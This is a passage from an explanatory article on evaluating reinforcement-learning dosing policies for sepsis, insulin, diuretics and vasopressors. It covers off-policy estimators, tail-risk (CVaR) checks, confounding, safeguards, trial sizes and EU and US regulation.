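The reward is a bigger worry. It gives 2 points when mean arterial pressure is between 65 and 90 mmHg and none otherwise, so a pressure of 64 scores the same as a pressure of 30. It also subtracts points for predicted levels of IL-6, a marker of inflammation. In the units the researchers use for their results, lowering IL-6 from 100 to 67 pg/mL for six hours earns about 2 points, as much as keeping blood pressure in range. Yet they acknowledge that nobody has established whether suppressing inflammation during surgery helps these patients.

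All the blood-pressure results come from running the policies inside a model learned from the records. The reported fall in vasopressor use, from 27.0% of episodes to 18.4%, was also predicted, not observed in patients. Yuan and colleagues say the records can't confirm the assumptions behind these estimates and call for a randomised trial, with clinicians overseeing the system, before anyone adopts it.

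## Checking tail safety before a policy reaches patients

Most of the results so far come from *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of past treatment decisions to estimate what would have happened if staff had followed a different policy. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) explains the problem using sepsis, where the aim is to estimate the average return of a new policy for fluids and vasopressors from the charts of patients whom clinicians treated without it.

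### Reweighting past patients

*Importance weighting* counts a past patient more heavily if the new policy would probably have given the same doses. Suppose clinicians gave similar patients dose A or dose B equally often, and the new policy would give A 80% of the time. Each recorded A then counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each recorded B counts 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. Over a whole course, patient $i$ has the weight

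$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}$$

Weighted importance sampling estimates the policy's mean return as $\sum_i w_iZ_i/\sum_i w_i$.

After ten decisions, a patient who received A every time has a weight of about 110, while one who received each dose five times has a weight of about 0.11. The first patient counts as much as 1,024 of the second kind, and only about one patient in 1,024 received A ten times in a row. The *effective sample size* measures how far the weight has concentrated:

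$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals the number of patients if all the weights are the same, and 1 if one patient has all the weight.

| Decisions per patient | Approximate effective sample size of 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| 1 | 735 |
| 5 | 215 |
| 10 | 46 |
| 20 | 2 |

With 28 decisions, the average for the insulin episodes described earlier, all 13,652 episodes would be worth two or three patients.

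The same collapse happens with hospital data. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested a sepsis policy on 500 patients from MIMIC-III. The effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight. Even a network trained only to imitate the clinicians reached only 2.46, because small differences at each decision multiply over a course of treatment.

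When deaths are rare, a policy usually looks safe if the evaluation weight collapses onto very few patients. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) set the return at 100 for survival and 0 for death, and about 94% of their patients survived. If nearly all the weight falls on one patient, that patient will probably be a survivor and the estimate will be close to 100. Their estimates were near 100 when the effective sample size was small and lower as it grew. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate therefore tends to select one whose evaluation has collapsed. Sun and Tang guarded against this by setting a minimum effective sample size.

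### Predicting outcomes instead

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) avoids weights by training a new value network for the policy under test. It uses the Bellman equation from the first section, but with the dose the tested policy would choose in the next state instead of the best dose. The estimate is the average predicted value at the start of treatment. Every record contributes, but the network has to extrapolate wherever the policy recommends doses that clinicians rarely gave.

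Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) is still much better than trusting the estimates of the network that produced the policy. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) compared the two in about 450 training runs on stroke records. The original networks' estimates of improvement were 5 to 131 times as large as those from FQE.

*Doubly robust* estimators start with the predictions and use weighted records to correct them. For a single decision, the estimate is

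$$\frac1n\sum_i\left[\sum_a\pi(a|s_i)\hat Q(s_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i|s_i)}\big(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 similar patients received dose H, the new policy would give H to everyone, and the network predicts a return of +10 for H, which leaves out the risk of catastrophe. Each of the 500 has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. If 15 of them had severe hypoglycaemia, the prediction was 110 points too high for each of those 15, so the correction is −15 × 20 × 110/10,000 = −3.3. The estimate becomes 6.7, which is the true mean of H. With enough data, the method gives the right answer if either the predictions or the clinicians' dose probabilities are correct.

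Over a long course of treatment, however, the correction uses the same multiplied weights as before. In the sepsis tests by Pei and colleagues, one policy had a doubly robust estimate of 1.14, even though returns could not exceed 1. The network that imitated clinicians had a doubly robust estimate of −0.48 and an FQE estimate of 0.58, while the clinicians scored about 0.67.

### Estimating the CVaR of an untried policy

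Importance weights can also give the whole distribution of returns. The estimated probability of a return of $x$ or lower is the share of the total weight that belongs to patients with such returns:

$$\hat F(x)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf 1[Z_i\le x]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Yash Chandak and colleagues, and separately Audrey Huang and colleagues, developed estimators of this kind in 2021. Once the distribution is known, CVaR at any level can be calculated from it. Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula still applies, with a weighted average replacing the ordinary one.

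Tail safety is hard to check because the new policy may cause harm through sequences of doses that clinicians avoided. Suppose severe hypoglycaemia occurs only after three insulin increases in a row, and then in 10% of cases. Clinicians raise the dose at 30% of checks and the new policy at 90%. Three increases in a row happen to 2.7% of recorded patients but would happen to 72.9% under the new policy, so each recorded patient who had them gets a weight of 27. With returns of −100 for severe hypoglycaemia and +10 otherwise, the new policy's true mean is 2.0 and its true CVaR at α = 0.1 is −70.

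A set of 1,000 records would contain 2.7 of these catastrophes on average. The next table shows the estimates when the weights add up to 1,000, as they do on average.

| Catastrophes in the records | Probability | Estimated mean | Estimated CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 10 | +10 |
| 1 | 18% | 7.0 | −20 |
| 2 | 25% | 4.1 | −49 |
| 3 | 22% | 1.1 | −79 |
| 4 or more | 29% | −1.9 or lower | −100 |

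Each catastrophe in the records lowers the estimated mean by 3 points and the estimated CVaR by 30, until catastrophes fill the tail. The overall effective sample size reveals little about this sensitivity because it doesn't show how many patients in the effective sample had a bad outcome. Studies that report effective sample size for the whole test set should also report it separately for patients who died or had other severe events.

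FQE can also use a distributional critic. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) applies one such method to sepsis records from MIMIC-III and reports better estimates of policy value, but this doesn't establish that the method estimates the tail accurately.

### When the reason for a dose is missing

All these estimators assume that the charts contain everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical charts, but at the bedside half look frail and half look robust. Frail patients have a 25% risk of death and robust patients a 5% risk, whichever dose they receive. Clinicians give dose A to 90% of the robust patients and 10% of the frail ones.

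Of the 500 patients who received A, about 35 died, or 7%. Importance weighting, FQE and the doubly robust method would all estimate 7% mortality if everyone received A. The true figure is 15%, and more records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. A similar error can arise when staff stop vasopressors because a patient has moved to comfort care. If the chart doesn't record that decision, stopping the drug appears to cause the death that follows.

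Rhee shows how convincing a false improvement can look. The study used 44,894 patients from a Korean stroke registry and trained a policy for drugs that prevent blood clots, with one decision in the acute phase and one at discharge. The reward was based mainly on disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). With a penalty for early deterioration included, FQE estimated that the policy improved on the doctors' decisions by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). That is only about 6% of one point on the disability scale, but it looks statistically secure.

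The *E-value*, a common sensitivity check, also supported the result. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a finding. It was about 18, which would normally be reassuring, but Rhee calculated it with a non-standard conversion.

Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment, subtracted the prediction from the reward, and adjusted the penalty for deterioration in a similar way. The improvement fell to 0.0025, with a p-value of 0.29. When disability was measured after a year instead, the improvement fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. Rhee attributes the original gains to *reward-embedded confounding*, meaning that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients were on arrival.

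In the one-year comparison, subtracting a number fixed before treatment should have made no difference. It lowers the value of every policy equally, so it can't change the true gap between two policies. The estimated gap did change, so something was wrong with the estimates. FQE may have adjusted poorly for severity, or the policy's 421 features may have lacked something that was among the 743 used for the predictions. Training may also have produced a different policy from each reward, although the best policy is the same for both. Other studies could run this check with little extra work. The subtraction can also remove some of a treatment's true benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate.

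Missing treatment records can also change how policies compare. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compares always giving intravenous fluid with never giving it, using sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and an organ-failure score on which lower is better. A standard method estimates 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with overlapping confidence intervals. A method that allows for unrecorded treatment estimates 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals far apart. The records don't show which method's assumption is right, but always giving fluid looks clearly better only under the second.

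### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known dispute over this kind of evidence concerns the AI Clinician, a sepsis system that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It sorted patients into clusters and learned which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor to give every four hours. Its policy scored better than the clinicians' decisions under weighted importance sampling. The researchers also reported that mortality was lowest when the clinicians' doses matched the system's. As with GLUCOSE, though, those patients may have been easier to treat.

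Russell Jeter and colleagues objected in 2019 that four-hour steps could miss rapid changes in a patient's condition. Blood pressure can fall and recover within one step, and the record then shows a dose and an average pressure but not which came first. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2021) found that changing the time step, the input features, the reward or the random starting point of training could substantially change the policy a sepsis algorithm learned. *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, in which rankings depended on the metric and the problem set-up, and random policies sometimes beat learned ones.

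Most later sepsis studies kept the four-hour step despite the early criticism. Sun and Tang ran the first controlled comparison they knew of, testing steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive care stays. They trained policies with Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning and tested each one on data divided at all four step lengths, converting doses between step lengths as needed.

Longer time steps made the evaluation look more reliable. For the more stable of the two families of policies, the effective sample size was 26 to 50 with one-hour test data and 306 to 341 with eight-hour data. The patients were the same, but the eight-hour data had fewer decisions at which a policy could differ from the clinicians. Merging decisions reduces the variance of the weights by discarding information about when each dose was given, so a higher effective sample size is not a reason to choose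 longer time steps.

Sun and Tang conclude that policies trained with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall. The evidence is modest because most estimates were within a few points of the clinicians' 94.1 and no step length was best in every comparison. Some of the FQE confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow. One policy's estimate was 94.38, which falls outside its own interval of 94.69 to 94.90.

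### When several estimators agree

Researchers often address doubts about one estimator by reporting several. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* reports a policy that beat clinicians on weighted importance sampling, FQE and a weighted doubly robust estimate. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) adds simulation in a learned model and uses all four methods to "triangulate" a policy's value. Researchers combine these methods because they fail in different ways, with importance weights becoming unstable and networks extrapolating badly. For this reason, Pei and colleagues treat agreement between their FQE and doubly robust estimates as more informative than either estimate alone.

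The two estimates in that study share the same predictions, as Pei and colleagues acknowledge, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The records available to correct those predictions amounted to an effective sample of about two patients. Pei and colleagues report a gain of 0.214 over the clinicians on a scale where survival scores +1 and death −1. Ignoring discounting, that gain would cut mortality from 15.2% to about 4.5%, and it is hard to believe that better choices of fluid and vasopressor alone could do this. They warn against reading the figure as a change in mortality.

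The methods also share errors that come from the data. In the bedside-frailty example, every method gives 7%. If 50 patients received dose H and none had a catastrophe, every method also estimates both the mean and the CVaR of always prescribing it as +10. A simulator has the same problem because it is fitted to the same charts. *EHR-MPC* (2026) also acknowledges that a policy may score well by exploiting the same model that planned its doses, a concern that applied to OGSRL's mortality estimate too.

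One of Sun and Tang's policies scored 96.9 under importance weighting and 94.6 under FQE, both above the clinicians' 94.1. The agreement between the two estimates means little, because the effective sample size was 2.2.

Disagreement between the estimates is more useful, since at least one of them must then be wrong. A good first test is to evaluate a policy that copies the clinicians, which should score about as well as they did. The doubly robust estimate of −0.48 for the imitation network showed that the evaluation was failing before anyone looked at the new policy.

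### A diuretic policy that mostly defers

A policy is much easier to evaluate if it departs from usual care only occasionally. In the example with doses A and B, 1,000 patients with ten decisions each give an effective sample size of 46. If the policy chooses doses with the same probabilities as the clinicians at seven of the ten decisions, the effective sample size is about 400.

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to loop diuretics, which remove excess fluid. Its policy decides each day whether a patient with breathing difficulty should receive one. The policy sorts patients into 60 states and defers to clinicians in the 36 where the choice seems to matter little. The researchers trained it on hospital stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 from 2019.

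The effective sample size was 3,168, far larger than in the sepsis studies. Estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%. The one-sided p-value was 0.03, but the 95% interval for the reduction ran from −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, which just includes no benefit. When Lee and colleagues removed the deferral, no policy had an effective sample size that reached 10% of the validation sample.

Nearly all of the estimated benefit seems to come from two states in which the policy always gives a diuretic and clinicians gave one only about a third of the time. Among the 2,152 stays that passed through either state, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, a reduction of about 34 deaths, compared with about 35 across the whole test set. The result therefore depends on whether clinicians were wrong to withhold diuretics from these patients, who were older than average and had mild kidney impairment.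 Lee and colleagues suggest that the kidney problems explain the hesitation and that the patients may still have benefited from diuretics. But the clinicians could also have had uncharted reasons, and similar results from three other estimators don't rule that out.

The evidence on deaths in this group is also thinner than it looks from the number of patients. The effective sample size was 550, so a death rate of 2.2% corresponds to about 12 deaths. Lee and colleagues name unmeasured confounding as a basic limitation and treat the study as a way to find promising policies for prospective testing.

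### Safeguards at the bedside

Fixed dose limits are the simplest protection that works even if every estimate of the tail is wrong. In the propofol–ketamine study, they stopped violations that a conservative penalty had allowed, and Rhee reports that guideline rules caught all the prohibited recommendations, which made up 6% of the total. The best limits depend on the patient's condition. For example, a rule could forbid raising insulin when glucose is already low or falling fast. A limit on the total dose over several hours could also catch a series of increases that are each ordinary but dangerous together.

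Upper dose limits don't prevent undertreatment, and they can change the policy's later decisions. If software cuts a vasopressor dose to the maximum, the patient may next enter a state that no one expected the policy to reach. Researchers should therefore evaluate the policy with its limits in place.

Abstention returns difficult decisions to clinicians, but the trigger matters. The diuretic policy defers only when the estimated difference between treatments is small, so it still recommends a treatment when the difference is large, which may be a sign of confounding or extrapolation. A safety rule should also require deferral when similar patients rarely received the recommended dose. The sepsis policy of Pei and colleagues gives priority to doses on which its value estimates agree, but it still recommends a dose when none qualifies.

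In *silent running*, the software makes recommendations for current patients, but staff don't see them. This can reveal late laboratory results, wrong units, patients unlike those in the records and frequent disagreement with clinicians. If dangerous recommendations are independent of one another, reviewing 2,995 decisions without finding any would rule out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Only about 107 insulin episodes would supply that many decisions, but errors in the same patient tend to cluster, so a safe plan would need more.

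Silent running can't show what the recommended doses would have done, because patients receive the clinicians' doses. But when a clinician's dose differs greatly from the recommended one, the hospital could ask the clinician to record why. These records would include some of the reasons for doses that are missing from old charts.

### Trials and the number of patients they need

After silent running, a cautious trial would let staff see the recommendations but require a clinician to approve every dose. In 2023, Guangyu Wang and colleagues reported an early trial in *Nature Medicine* that used reinforcement learning to recommend insulin for 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, but the trial had no comparison group, so ordinary hospital care may account for some of the fall. The trial was also far too small to assess rare harm.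 Even if none of 16 patients has severe hypoglycaemia, the true rate could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence.

The calculation used earlier for records without catastrophes gives the size of trial needed to rule out a particular rate of harm.

| Rate of harm to rule out | Patients needed if none is harmed | Patients needed if one is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 157 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
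| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

These are minimum sizes, and a trial that passes only if no patient is harmed will often fail even if the policy is safe enough. If the true rate is 0.05%, there is only a 22% chance that a trial of 2,995 patients will have no cases. Vulnerable groups also need their own sample sizes. If 5% of patients have failing kidneys, ruling out a 1% rate among them takes 299 such patients, or about 6,000 patients overall.

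When usual care also causes harm, the trial needs a comparison group. Suppose 1% of patients have severe hypoglycaemia under usual care and the policy is equally safe. Showing that the policy doesn't raise the rate to 2% takes about 1,200 patients in each group, with a one-sided 5% error rate and 80% power. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, it takes about 12,400 in each group.

Staged trials limit how much harm can occur before anyone notices. A hospital could begin with small dose changes in closely watched patients, set stopping rules in advance, and widen the permitted range only after enough patients have completed each stage. However, if clinicians check every dose during the trial, a good result applies only to that arrangement. If they reject the most dangerous recommendations, the trial provides little evidence about what would happen without their checks, or with tired staff who approve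 doses automatically. Trials should therefore record every rejected dose along with the patient's outcome.

Lee and colleagues call for prospective studies that follow DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for the early clinical evaluation of decision-support systems. The guideline helps readers judge a trial, but a small trial still provides little information about rare events.

### What regulators require

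Medical-device law in the European Union and the United States doesn't set a CVaR limit or any other numerical limit on tail risk for dosing policies. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health or make surgery necessary, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Under this rule, a vasopressor policy seems to belong in class III. An independent organisation (a notified body) must assess the manufacturer's clinical evidence and risk controls before the product goes on sale.

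In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. A neural network that compares the estimated values of 25 doses would have difficulty meeting this condition. Adding a written explanation may not help. Pei and colleagues' system generates one for each dose, but only after it has chosen the dose, and they don't present the text as an account of how it made the choice. Software that directly controls a pump gives clinicians no recommendation to review.

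A trial of a device that could seriously harm participants generally needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as well as an ethics board. Since 2022, American law has let the agency approve a plan for later changes to a device, so that the manufacturer doesn't need separate permission for each one. If a company retrains a dosing policy on new records, the plan should include a new check for rare harm after each retraining, because the old version's safety record provides no evidence about doses that only the new version recommends.
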